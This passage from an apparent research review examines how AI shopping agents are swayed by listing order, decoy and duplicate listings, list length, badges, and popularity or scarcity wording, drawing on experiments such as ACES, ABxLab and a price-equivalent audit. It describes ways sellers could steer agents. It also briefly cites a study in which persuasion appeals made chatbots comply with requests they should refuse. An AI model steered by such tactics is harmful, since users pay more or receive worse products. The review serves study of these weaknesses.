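Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much a seller could raise its price when its listing moves from the bottom row to the top row and still keep the same selection share. The increase was 113% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Buecheler and colleagues got very different results. They measured how much more the first-listed product could cost before a model switched to the other, using the same method they had used for cues. The two products were matched and neither carried a cue. The premium was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon's Nova Micro, which barely respond to price, had not switched even at a premium of 80%.

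Both results can be right, because price decides a choice between otherwise identical products far more easily than one between different products. When one of two identical products cost 2% more, GPT-4o chose it in only 2% of trials. Order decides the choice only when the prices are the same, and in that case every model in the audit chose the first product nearly every time. GPT-4o's figure of 1.0% means only that it switched somewhere between the tested premiums of 0% and 2%.

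In ACES, the weights for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that halving the price of a product with a 10% selection share raises that share to about 25%. Moving the product from the bottom row to the top at the same price raises it to about 27%. A move up the page "worth a doubling of price" therefore helps about as much as a big discount, which usually still fails to win the sale. ABxLab gives some independent support for the limited influence of price. In a side experiment with differing products, Cherep and colleagues found that even a 100% price difference had only a modest effect on which one the agents chose.

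The precise figure of 113% is still doubtful, because it lies at the edge of what ACES tested. Allouah and colleagues multiplied prices by random factors, which at least doubled the original price for only about one listing in a hundred. The logit model covers that range by assuming that equal proportional increases in price have the same effect. Cherep and colleagues found something more like a threshold, where being clearly cheaper helps but being cheaper still adds little. If agents respond to price that way, a single price weight will be too low for small differences and too high for large ones. Gemini's 17% is the safest of the three figures because it is well inside the tested range.

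The experiments also have no model in common. ACES tested models from the first half of 2025, and the audit's two Claude models are newer, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. Models differed widely even within one experiment, with GPT-4o mini at 14% and Nova Micro at 80% or more.

The format also matters. Buecheler and colleagues repeated the choice with both product cards in a single screenshot. The model took the first card in 100% of trials at equal prices, and in 78% when one card cost 30% more. If the more expensive card came first in half of those trials, as it did in the text version, the model must have chosen it at least 56% of the time when it came first. On that assumption, the first slot in a screenshot was worth a price difference of more than 30%, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o reading the same kind of cards as text. Screenshots can't fully explain the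 ACES figures, though, because its JSON lists also produced large position effects.

Even in text, being listed first helps a product more when its listing also has a cue. GPT-4o accepted a premium of 16.2% for the headphones with the best-seller sentence when their card came first and 10.1% when it came second. With "Recommended by audio experts", the premiums were 25.7% and 13.1%. Moving the cued product from first to second also moves its rival into first, so each gap counts the effect of the slot twice. The effect is roughly 3 points for the best-seller sentence and 6 for the expert recommendation, compared with 1 point when neither product had a cue.

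The low figure fits a shopper whose agent is comparing the same item at two stores, with nothing else to separate the offers. For an agent choosing among eight different lamps for someone who asked only for a lamp, the ACES result is the better guide, if read as evidence of a large effect rather than a precise estimate of 113%. Applying the audit's price steps to pages of differing products would test this interpretation.

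### When position costs the user money

If two options are equally good for the user, an agent that always picks the first does the user no harm, though it may disadvantage the seller listed second. A fair amount of evidence suggests that order works mostly as a tie-break of this kind. In the audit, GPT-4o chose the first option in 56% of all trials but in about 65% of those where the cue was weak. In ABxLab, order effects were mostly small unless ratings and prices were equal.

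*Advertising to Agents* (2026) found the same in a different setting, where models chose between software tools by reading their listings. When the listings were identical, two small OpenAI models each chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. Order mattered most when the listings gave the models no basis for choosing. The direction varied here too. With two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%.

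Listings that a model treats as equally good may not be equally good for the user. If the first listing is a $130 pair of headphones and a store lower down the list sells the same pair for less, the audit's figures suggest that GPT-4o would still choose the first listing when it costs about $1.30 more, and GPT-4o mini when it costs about $18 more. Nova Micro might choose it even when it costs over $100 more. For most people $1.30 is negligible and $100 is not, so a test of price sensitivity is more informative about this risk than a test of position alone.

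A careful model can still lose its user money if something else on the page makes it less sensitive to price, as a cue does for GPT-4o, or if it pays before a better offer arrives. When a seller can get first place with an advertisement or a fake deal, listing order is no longer random, and small losses add up in the same direction.

### Newer models and possible causes

Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is the newest model in the audit with a measured response to order. It returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Buecheler and colleagues tested its September 2026 version. At equal prices and with no cue, Jev chose the first card every time. It switched away from that card for a very small saving, but a cue made it far more dependent on order than GPT-4o. With the sentence naming a product the number one best seller, Jev still chose that product at a 26% premium if its card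 came first, but stopped choosing it at 4.2% if its card came second.

Why the order of options affects software that reads all of them is an open question. One of the two main kinds of explanation concerns the models' architecture. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they process text in sequence and each word can draw only on the words before it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of model on the same list-recall task. The autoregressive model remembered the start of the list best and tended to begin there. The other, a T5 model that reads the whole input in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) lists a related cause, the "attention sink", in which models give the first few tokens a disproportionate share of their attention, the mechanism that weighs one part of a text against another.

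Based on architecture alone, one would expect models to generally prefer whatever comes first. That fits the audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour with JSON lists, but not the 12 ABxLab models that favoured the second product, Claude's preference for the second tool, or a Gemini update that changed which row the model favoured.

The other explanation for position bias is training. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studied retrievers, the models that find passages relevant to a query. It trained eight retrievers with different architectures on data that controlled where the relevant material appeared, and found that the data determined the direction of the bias. Later stages of training may add more bias. Developers often tune a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found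 that strong reward models favour answers by their place in a list, and argues that tuning could pass this bias on to the language model.

Training more easily explains why models differ, and why a new version of the same model can behave differently. But these studies measured recall, retrieval and scoring, so applying their conclusions to shopping is a guess. Some apparent position preferences may also come from the agent's routine, such as buying from the page already open or paying as soon as an offer is good enough.

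## Decoy listings and other additions to the choice set

Sellers and platforms can influence an agent's choice between two products by adding another listing, even if the agent never buys the added product. Marketing researchers call a listing added for this purpose a decoy. A decoy differs from a fake bargain, which the seller wants the agent to buy.

### What makes a listing a decoy

Suppose an agent is choosing between two desk lamps, A and B, and the seller of B then lists a third lamp, D:

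| Lamp | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | 4.2 stars |
| B | $90 | 4.7 stars |
| D | $100 | 4.6 stars |

D costs more than B and has a lower rating, so an agent that can see B has no reason to buy D. A does not dominate D in this way, because D has a better rating than A, so D is called asymmetrically dominated. Huber, Payne and Puto described the attraction effect in 1982, in which adding a decoy like D draws people towards the option that dominates it, called the target (here, B). *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which a chooser who favoured A over B when only those two were listed favours B once D is added.

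Researchers often discuss the decoy effect alongside two related effects. In the compromise effect, an option gains share because a new option makes it the middle choice. In the similarity effect, a new option takes share mainly from the options that resemble it.

There are several explanations of how a lamp nobody should buy could help B. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* explains it by how options rank on each attribute. A simple tally of how many other lamps each lamp beats on each attribute illustrates the idea. Before D is listed, A beats B on price and B beats A on rating, so they tie. Once D is listed, A beats two lamps on price and none on rating, for a total of two, while B beats two on rating and one on price, for a total of three.

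Other theories base their predictions on how far apart the options are, and those predictions differ even on the direction of the effect. Guo and colleagues review two of them. Adding D increases the price spread from $30 to $40 and leaves the rating spread at half a star. Under focusing, the wider spread draws more attention to price, which helps A. Under relative thinking, the wider spread makes the $30 gap between A and B count for less, which helps B.

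The tally may be the better guide for AI agents. Cherep and colleagues found that their agents' choices seemed to depend more on which product was better on an attribute than on how much better it was. An agent like that behaves much like a chooser that counts rankings, which gives some reason to expect decoys to work on it. This is only a guess, since the experiment did not include decoys.

### Why a plain logit cannot detect a decoy

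The conditional logit model, which turns each option's score into a probability, cannot produce the attraction effect because of a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the ratio between two options' shares does not depend on what else is on the list.

Under a plain logit, if lamps A and B each have a score of 0, they split the choices evenly. If D is added with a score of −2, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 0.135, and the shares become 47%, 47% and 6%. D takes share from A and B in proportion to what they had. Changing D's score changes how much it takes, but not the ratio of A's share to B's. Adding D can therefore only lower B's share.

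The ACES results come from a model with no term for decoy effects. If an agent did respond to decoys, the model would still estimate weights for price, rating and position, but the decoys' influence would be mixed into them. Allouah and colleagues randomised prices and ratings, so on many of their pages one listing must have beaten another on both by chance. The agents' choices on those pages may well include a decoy effect, but detecting it would require adding a term for it to the model.

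*DeepHalo* (2026) describes models that have such terms. In these, an option's score can change with the other options in the set:

score of B when D is listed = B's own score + v

If v is positive, D helps B, as in the attraction effect. If v is negative, D hurts B, as in the similarity effect. With v = 0.3 in the lamp example, B's exponential rises from 1 to 1.35, and the shares look like this:

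| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before D is listed | 50% | 50% | – |
| D listed, plain logit | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| D listed, attraction effect (v = 0.3) | 40% | 54% | 5% |

A weak attraction effect can exist without increasing B's sales, because D also takes some purchases. In this example, B's share rises only if v exceeds about 0.13. Below that, B gains relative to A while its own share falls. An experiment that tracked only B's share would miss the effect, but comparing the ratio of B to A with and without D would reveal it. A seller who owns both B and D doesn't mind when D takes sales from B, but anyone who buys D pays $10 extra for a lower-rated lamp.

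### Decoys work on people mostly when the options are numbers

The attraction effect in people is strong when researchers describe every option in numbers and weak in most other settings. It was weak in 19 studies with more natural stimuli and in a field experiment on a flight aggregator. The shift was about 1% across 3.6 million wine purchases.

Shopping agents see products in a form closer to the setting where the decoy effect is strong. They receive catalogue results as text, with a price, star rating and review count for each product. A person shopping for a lamp would see photographs and might care mainly about the shape of the shade. If decoys work because of the numbers, agents that shop from catalogue data could be more vulnerable to them than people.

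But models do not share all of people's habits. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built language-model copies of real people by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. When they put new questions to the people and their copies in 19 studies, the answers correlated at only 0.20 on average. One of the five distortions they document is "hyper-rationality". If that extends to decoys, a model could be less susceptible to them than the person it shops for.

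### Tests on language models

Itzhak and colleagues ran one of the early tests, *Instructed to Bias*, on models that are now outdated, including members of the GPT-3 family. They found decoy effects, which were stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction, similarity, compromise and repulsion effects in tests of several GPT models. In repulsion, a decoy pushes choices away from its target. The effects also appeared when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision, which is closer to how people use a shopping assistant. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes. Because the models showed both attraction and repulsion, a seller who adds a decoy to promote a product could push choices away from it if the decoy is slightly different.

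The most detailed published numbers come from health information. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had nine models rate the credibility of three articles at a time, on a five-point scale, for questions about COVID-19 treatments. One article was correct. Another, the target, was misinformation dressed up with details such as research centres and participant numbers. The third was either a random article or a decoy, an obviously false article on the same subtopic as the target. In one version, the model worked through four searches in a row and could see its own earlier ratings. In the other, it judged each search separately. These are GPT-4o's average ratings of the misinformation target:

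| Treatment | Four searches in a row: no decoy | Four searches in a row: decoy | Separate searches: no decoy | Separate searches: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drugs (ACE inhibitors and ARBs) | 3.02 | 3.51 | 3.06 | 3.14 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 2.88 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.44 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.26 | 3.54 |

When GPT-4o could see its earlier ratings, it rated the misinformation more credible on all three topics if a decoy was present. When each search was separate, only the increase for monoclonal antibodies was statistically significant. This would suggest that an agent comparing products over a long session is more susceptible to decoys than one that reads a single list.

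There are reasons to be careful with this result. GPT-4o rated the hydroxychloroquine decoy at 3.57, above the target's 3.27, so the decoy wasn't the worse article by the model's own ratings. Adding the decoy also meant removing a random article, often a credible one, which may explain some of the difference. And the model only rated the articles; it didn't have to choose one. Liu and He report that in the groups with a decoy, the models still generally rated the correct article highest.

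The other models also differed in how they responded to the decoy. GPT-4o mini's rating of the target rose with a decoy on one topic and fell from 4.04 to 3.53 on another. GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging searches separately, rated the target lower on all three topics with the decoy present, which looks like repulsion. Among the 540 people who did the same task, Liu and He found no consistent effect overall. An effect appeared only in some subgroups, such as people who opened the decoy before the target, and only on one topic.

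### Adding an option changes the odds, though not always as a decoy should

Two studies from 2026 tested IIA directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on six conditions for rational choice and found that they did worst on IIA. The largest failures came from models with severe position bias, such as Gemma 4. This matters for decoy tests because adding a listing also moves the others, so a position effect can look like a decoy effect unless the experimenter shuffles the order.

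In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Jev sorted texts, such as messages from bank customers, into categories. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label and measured how the odds between the original two changed. They controlled for order by running every arrangement of the labels.

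Every kind of added label changed the odds between the two original labels. Even an unrelated label, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted them, typically by enough to turn an even split into about 55–45 after subtracting the random variation between identical calls. This rarely changed the top answer when the answer was clear. For one set of banking messages, adding an unrelated or similar label changed the top answer 5–6% of the time, and some of those changes were noise. When the two original labels were close rivals, the top answer changed 14–16% of the time.

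Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. Jev therefore showed a similarity effect, the opposite of what the attraction effect predicts. The added label was not a true decoy, because it was not worse on every count than the label it resembled. The test shows that Jev violates IIA, but it does not show how Jev would treat lamp D.

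### No published test with a shopping agent

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have added a dominated listing to a shop that an agent was browsing and measured the effect on the other products. Two studies are similar enough to be mistaken for such an experiment.

*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) includes a "decoy effect" among ten sales techniques, but it changes the product's own description instead of adding a listing, for example with the sentence "Similarly priced products have less features." The model has the rivals' details, so it can check this claim. The results were inconsistent across six models: three sizes of Llama, two Claude Sonnet models (3.5 and 3.7) and Mistral Large 2. For cameras, this kind of description raised the recommendation rate by about 13 percentage points with Mistral and lowered it by 18 or 19 with the two Claude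 models. In each case, only two or three of the ten cameras showed a significant change.

The three-product test in ABxLab adds a product, but its 20 sets of three were ordinary products from the shop, and the researchers varied the cues. They did not show the agents the same products with one removed, which is the comparison a decoy test needs. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and the effect was largest for o3. In the lamp example, o3 would probably buy B with or without D. These results suggest that a decoy could change the choice only when the agent is close to undecided, or when the target is the cheaper, lower-rated product.

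An agent might also buy the decoy. In Allouah and colleagues' rating test, every listing but one was dominated. GPT-4o usually bought a dominated listing, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. The rating gap was only 0.1 stars, the same as between B and D, although D is also more expensive.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would show an agent A and B, then A, B and D, with the positions shuffled, and compare how often the agent chose B relative to A. The main difficulty is sample size. Detecting a rise in B's share from 50% to 55% with standard statistical confidence takes about 1,600 trials of each version. Detecting a one-point rise from 50%, about the size of the shift in the wine data, takes about 40,000 of each.

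Models that always choose the same lamp pose another problem, because a decoy cannot raise a share that is already 100%. The price steps that Buecheler and colleagues used for cues would get around this. The experimenter would raise B's price until the agent chose B as often as A, first without D and then with it. The difference between the two prices would be the decoy's price-equivalent. D's price would have to rise in step with B's so that D remained the worse deal. Until someone runs such a test, economic models that include decoys, such as one of collusion between sellers, have to rely on assumptions about how strong decoys are.

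### Clone listings

A seller doesn't have to design a worse product to fill up a list. It can list the same product again under another title.

Under a logit model, each added copy of a product raises the total share of choices that its listings win. If a product and its rival split choices evenly, adding a copy gives three options with equal scores, so the two copies together take two-thirds. A lamp that wins only 20% of choices against its rival would win 33% with two listings, 50% with four and 56% with five, with no change in quality or price.

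Economists have long treated this as a flaw in the logit, using the example of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. A logit predicts that the commuter now drives only a third of the time, even though the new color gives drivers no reason to switch. An alternative theory, elimination by aspects, gives the sensible answer that the car keeps its half of the trips and the two buses split the other half. In this theory, people choose by looking for features that set options apart, and the two buses share all their relevant features.

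Rajput and colleagues tested Jev on this disagreement by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label as the copy. On average, the right label's probability fell from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas a logit predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase therefore took nearly all its share from the label it copied. But it got only about a third of that label's share, whereas elimination by aspects predicts an even split.

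Two other systems in the same study did much worse. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, which is almost exactly what a logit does. The other was a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options listed in its prompt. Applied to a rival that starts with half the choices, the average shifts in the study would leave it with these shares after its competitor adds one copy:

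| System | Rival's share after one copy |
|---|---|
| Elimination by aspects (theory) | 50% |
| Jev | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 39% |
| Kev-4B | 36% |
| Logit (theory) | 33% |

This was a labelling task, and a paraphrased label is a less exact copy than a second listing of the same lamp with the same photograph and specifications. A capable agent that notices two listings are for the same lamp has good reason to treat them as one option. But the table suggests that how a developer builds the selection step matters. An agent that scores each listing separately and then picks one with probability proportional to its score would be easy to exploit with copies. If it always picked the highest-scoring listing, identical copies would help only in ties.

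Copies can also help a seller without affecting how the model chooses, because each copy that ranks well pushes another store's product off the list. In Search Engine Journal's search, the candle seller filled every place, leaving no rival products on the list.

A duplicate listing can also act as a decoy. A seller can list the same lamp twice, at almost no cost, and charge $10 more for one listing, making it the worse deal. An agent that misses the price difference may pay the extra $10. Even an agent that notices it can lose out if the contrast makes the cheaper listing seem more attractive than it should. In the labelling test, the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording for a quarter of the texts, so wording alone can decide which copy an agent picks.

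### Longer lists

In Magentic Marketplace, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' benefit by amounts ranging from 4% with GPT-4o to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list should never hurt a perfect shopper, who can ignore anything unhelpful.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, unlike most of the models, contacted more businesses as the list grew, but its customers did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that some models, such as GPT-4.1, are good at guessing from a list which businesses to contact, while extra results confuse other models. They also suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context window and bring in poor early offers.

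The researchers call this a paradox of choice, after the idea that people can choose worse, or not at all, when they have more options. In at least one case, the effect in people had a different cause. Guo and colleagues cite a field experiment in which larger sets of recommendations reduced purchases, partly because they discouraged people from starting to search. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did search, but had trouble afterwards.

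In a catalogue search there are no offers to wait for, so part of this problem disappears. How much remains depends on how the agent chooses. If one product clearly suits the user and scores 3, while the rest are mediocre and score 0, a logit chooser picks the right product 91% of the time from three listings, 51% from 20 and 17% from 100. The rate falls because each mediocre product adds its own small chance of being picked. A platform, or a seller with many listings, could use this to make a good product less likely to be chosen without changing its position or description.

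Jev held up much better than that. When Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list from 2 labels to 255, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% if the extra labels had nothing to do with the task. With plausible extra labels, accuracy barely changed up to 64 labels and fell about 1.5 points at 255. It seems odd that irrelevant options did more harm than relevant ones, and Rajput and colleagues don't explain why. Kev-4B, the system that scores each option separately, lost the most accuracy. On texts where two labels were close rivals, adding unrelated labels lowered its accuracy from 74.7% to 57.8%, and Jev's from 72.9% to 62.7%.

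The odds between two options can also shift steadily as a list grows. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on two versions of an openly available decision model. Each time the number of options doubled, the model favoured the right answer over one fixed rival more strongly, with a modest increase in one version and a large one in the other. In Jev, unrelated extra options shifted the odds the other way.

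These results suggest that measurements from short lists may not apply to long ones. ABxLab's main results and those of the price-equivalent audit come from pairs of products, and ACES used lists of eight. If the odds between two products depend on how many others are listed, the effect of a badge in a pair, or the advantage of the top row in a list of eight, may be larger or smaller among 20 search results. Cherep and colleagues found that cues generally worked less well with three products than with two, which is consistent with this.

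Judging each option separately can keep additions to the list from affecting the comparison. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label and picked the label with the strongest yes. Adding other labels then barely changed the scores. But this method picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list at once, and with 128 labels its accuracy was 69%, against 85% for the whole list. The loss in accuracy could be larger or smaller for shopping. Whether a $90 lamp is a good buy depends on what the other lamps cost, so an agent that judges each lamp alone avoids the influence of decoys but also loses information it needs.

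## Badges, endorsements and sponsored labels

A platform or seller can also attach a cue to one listing without changing the list or its order. Platforms can add an "Overall Pick" badge or a "Sponsored" label, and sellers can add a sentence about best-sellers or expert approval to the description. The experiments in this section gave the agents little or no way to check whether a cue was true.

### What the platform's badge is worth

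Allouah and colleagues used the choices in ACES to estimate the weight of the "Overall Pick" badge at 1.060 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.802 for GPT-4.1 and 1.897 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If Claude picks a product 10% of the time, the product's odds of selection are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. The badge multiplies those odds by exp(1.060) = 2.886, raising them to 0.321, which is a selection share of 0.321 / 1.321 = 24.3%. The same calculation gives 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini.

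The badge's weight can also be expressed as a price increase. Claude's weight on the logarithm of price is −1.623, so the seller could multiply the price by exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92, a rise of 92%, before the higher price cancelled the badge's effect. The equivalent rise is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. These figures have the same weakness as the price-equivalent of the top row, because few listings in ACES cost that much more than usual. Star ratings are a safer basis for comparison. Dividing the badge's weight by the weight on ratings gives an equivalent of about 0.2 stars for Claude, 0.1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for Gemini.

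The badge also worked in the JSON-list version of the test. The table shows the final percentage under each label for a product that starts at 10%. The figures in the scarcity column come from applying the same conversion to the published weights.

| Model and format | "Overall Pick" | "Sponsored" | "Only X Remaining" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, screenshot | 24.3% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1, screenshot | 19.9% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
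| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot | 42.6% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, JSON list | 58.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, JSON list | 55.6% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JSON list | 72.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |

The badge had a much larger effect in the list than on the page, partly because the models responded more strongly to nearly everything in the list, including price. Measured in rating stars, the badge's effect hardly changed for Claude (0.22 stars on the page and 0.26 in the list), but it doubled for GPT-4.1 (0.10 to 0.21) and rose for Gemini (0.35 to 0.56). A platform that serves agents through a data feed therefore probably has more power over their choices than one whose pages they read as images.

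### Popularity claims and expert endorsements

ABxLab tested ten sentences, two each for endorsement, popularity, scarcity, bad news and special offers. The claim that the product was a top pick of the review site Wirecutter had the strongest effect in every round of the experiment. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second and "This product is a best seller!" third. For the two bad-news sentences, such as a notice that a newer version exists, Cherep and colleagues measured the push towards the other product.

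On pairs with equal ratings and prices, GPT-4o had the largest average response, at 62 percentage points, followed by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at 53 to 57. People saw only the original pairs, where their response was 9.9 points and only eight of the 17 models had a larger one.

Some models look resistant to the cue on the original pairs but follow it when the products' ratings and prices match. o3 moved by 7.7 points on the original pairs, less than people did, and by 48 points on the matched ones. GPT-5 went from 13 to 53. These models mostly chose the better-rated product when there was one and otherwise followed the cue. A few models barely responded to the cue in any round, but not because they judged the products well. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, bought whichever product it saw first.

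Because ABxLab's headline figures average over ten sentences, they say little about which claims work. The price-equivalent audit of Buecheler and colleagues priced each sentence separately. These are GPT-4o's price-equivalents:

| Sentence on the product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 15.0% |
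| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.9% |
| "Recommended by coffee experts." | not tested | 21.6% |
| "A product that people love." | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| A note about the printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Vague praise was worth no more than the note about the serial number. Popularity claims were worth almost nothing at 1,000 customers but a great deal at 10,000. The larger number may not be the cause, since the stronger claims also add "best-selling" and "#1". The weaker claims may also have added no information. In the example Buecheler and colleagues print, both pairs of headphones already show 4,400 ratings, so the model could have inferred that over 1,000 people had bought each pair.

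The effect of an expert endorsement depended on whether the experts' field matched the product. An endorsement from audio experts was worth about 20% on headphones but about 2% on a coffee machine, roughly the same as the serial number. In 144 trials with equal prices, Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities, never chose the coffee machine that audio experts recommended.

The length of the best-seller sentence explains little of this. When the other product carried a neutral sentence of similar length, the best-seller sentence was still worth 10.6% on headphones.

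The effects of different cues also seem to add up. Buecheler and colleagues tested every combination of a mild popularity claim, a store associate's recommendation and a low-stock notice, with filler sentences in the empty slots. They found no sign that one cue strengthened or weakened another, though with six product pairs they could have missed a moderate interaction. If the result holds, sellers have a reason to use several cues at once.

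### The same sentence across models

The results for GPT-4o do not carry over to other models. These are the price-equivalents on headphones:

| Model | "#1 best-selling" claim | Audio experts | "Only a few left in stock." | Nine in ten keep it, against one in ten returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
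| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Jev | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Price sensitivity differs between models, so Nova Micro's row especially isn't comparable with the others. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet are a fairer comparison because they are about equally sensitive to price. Claude chose the expert-recommended headphones in 75% of trials at equal prices, so the claim did influence it. But it switched away from them at a premium of 1.6%, while GPT-4o did so only at 19.8%. Price sensitivity alone can't explain a gap that large.

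Jev's figures also depend on the format of the product information. With the same text prompt as the chat models, the sentence about 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% on headphones and 1.6% on coffee machines. In an earlier run, with the product cards given as structured data, it was worth 10.8% and more than 26%, respectively. The ACES result points the same way, though the two tests involve different models and cues.

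Filandrianos and colleagues showed models ten products, let them recommend any number, and repeated this 100 times. Adding "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to a coffee machine's description raised the six models' average recommendation rates for it by 22 to 42 percentage points. Those averages cover only the machines whose rate changed significantly (six to ten of the ten, depending on the model), so they overstate the typical gain. Popularity wording affected fewer products in real laptop listings from Amazon, where the descriptions were longer and already full of sales talk. For three of the laptops, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13%, and from 12% to 32%.

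Expert endorsements were much less effective in that study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended one endorsed coffee machine 20 points less often and one endorsed camera 20 points more often, and the other models were about as inconsistent. Filandrianos and colleagues worked their endorsements into many rewritten descriptions, while the audit added the same sentence each time. The wording "Recommended by audio experts" may just be unusually effective.

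### Scarcity, where the studies disagree

Human shoppers tend to respond to "only a few left", which is why shops use it so much. Language models respond to scarcity in some settings, but the results for shopping are mixed. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which appeals to scarcity, expert authority and popularity made chatbots more likely to comply with requests they should refuse.

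In ACES, when the models saw screenshots, the "Only X Remaining" tag made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and slightly lowered the product's share with Gemini. When they saw a JSON list, the tag lowered the share with all three, from 10% to between 5.4% and 7.0%.

In the price audit, GPT-4o nearly always chose the headphones labeled "Only a few left in stock" when prices were equal, but stopped choosing them at a premium of under 2%. GPT-4o mini behaved similarly, choosing them in 88% of trials at equal prices. Claude Sonnet chose them in only 19% of trials, so the notice made it less likely to pick them. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence and warn against reading the result as immunity to scarcity notices in general.

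Filandrianos and colleagues found that scarcity and exclusivity wording can make models recommend a product less often. Where scarcity wording significantly changed a coffee machine's recommendation rate, the rate fell by an average of 13.5 to 22 points, depending on the model. Wording that presented the product as exclusive caused larger drops, of 24 to 30 points for coffee machines and up to 46 for cameras. The drops mostly affected products the models had ranked high.

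ABxLab is a partial exception. When ratings and prices matched, both of its scarcity sentences, a one-hour offer and a "limited edition" label, had significant effects on the models' choices, though the best-seller sentence had a larger effect.

A study in Harvard Business Review (2026) tested whether AI models respond to eight common promotional devices: star ratings, purchase counts, scarcity notices, countdown timers, struck-through prices, vouchers, bundles and guarantees. According to a summary by the Global Retail Alliance, the researchers had GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite choose from a grid of products. They ran 1,000 rounds for each model with each of four products (a phone, a fitness watch, a washing machine and a mouse pad). Only star ratings swayed all the models in the way they sway people. Scarcity notices and struck-through prices had inconsistent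 or negative effects. The researchers also warn marketers that more advanced agents may penalise obvious sales tactics instead of ignoring them.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the experiments asked. If two products are otherwise the same, almost any difference can break the tie, which would explain how a sentence can win 95% of trials and lose to a 2% discount. Among products that really differ, a tie-breaker has little effect. Low stock is also ambiguous, since it may mean that other people are buying the product, which counts in its favour, or that it will sell out before the user orders, which makes it a poor suggestion. That could be why scarcity did worst in the study where the models suggested products for someone to consider later, though nobody has tested this explanation.

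No model in the audit responded to a low-stock notice strongly enough to support a price premium of more than about 2%, and with several models the notice reduced sales.

### Is it sensible to follow a badge?

Calling these effects biases is open to objection, because a shop has information about its products that an agent doesn't, such as how many customers return them. If the shop marks one of eight staplers as its overall pick, an agent that can't otherwise tell them apart has good reason to choose it, and people respond to such badges too. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badge at random, so in ACES it gave no evidence of quality, but the models had no information that would reveal this.

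Some results fit this defence well. Experts in the relevant field influenced GPT-4o, while experts in the wrong field had almost no effect and vague claims had none. If any flattering sentence could sway the model, they would have worked too.

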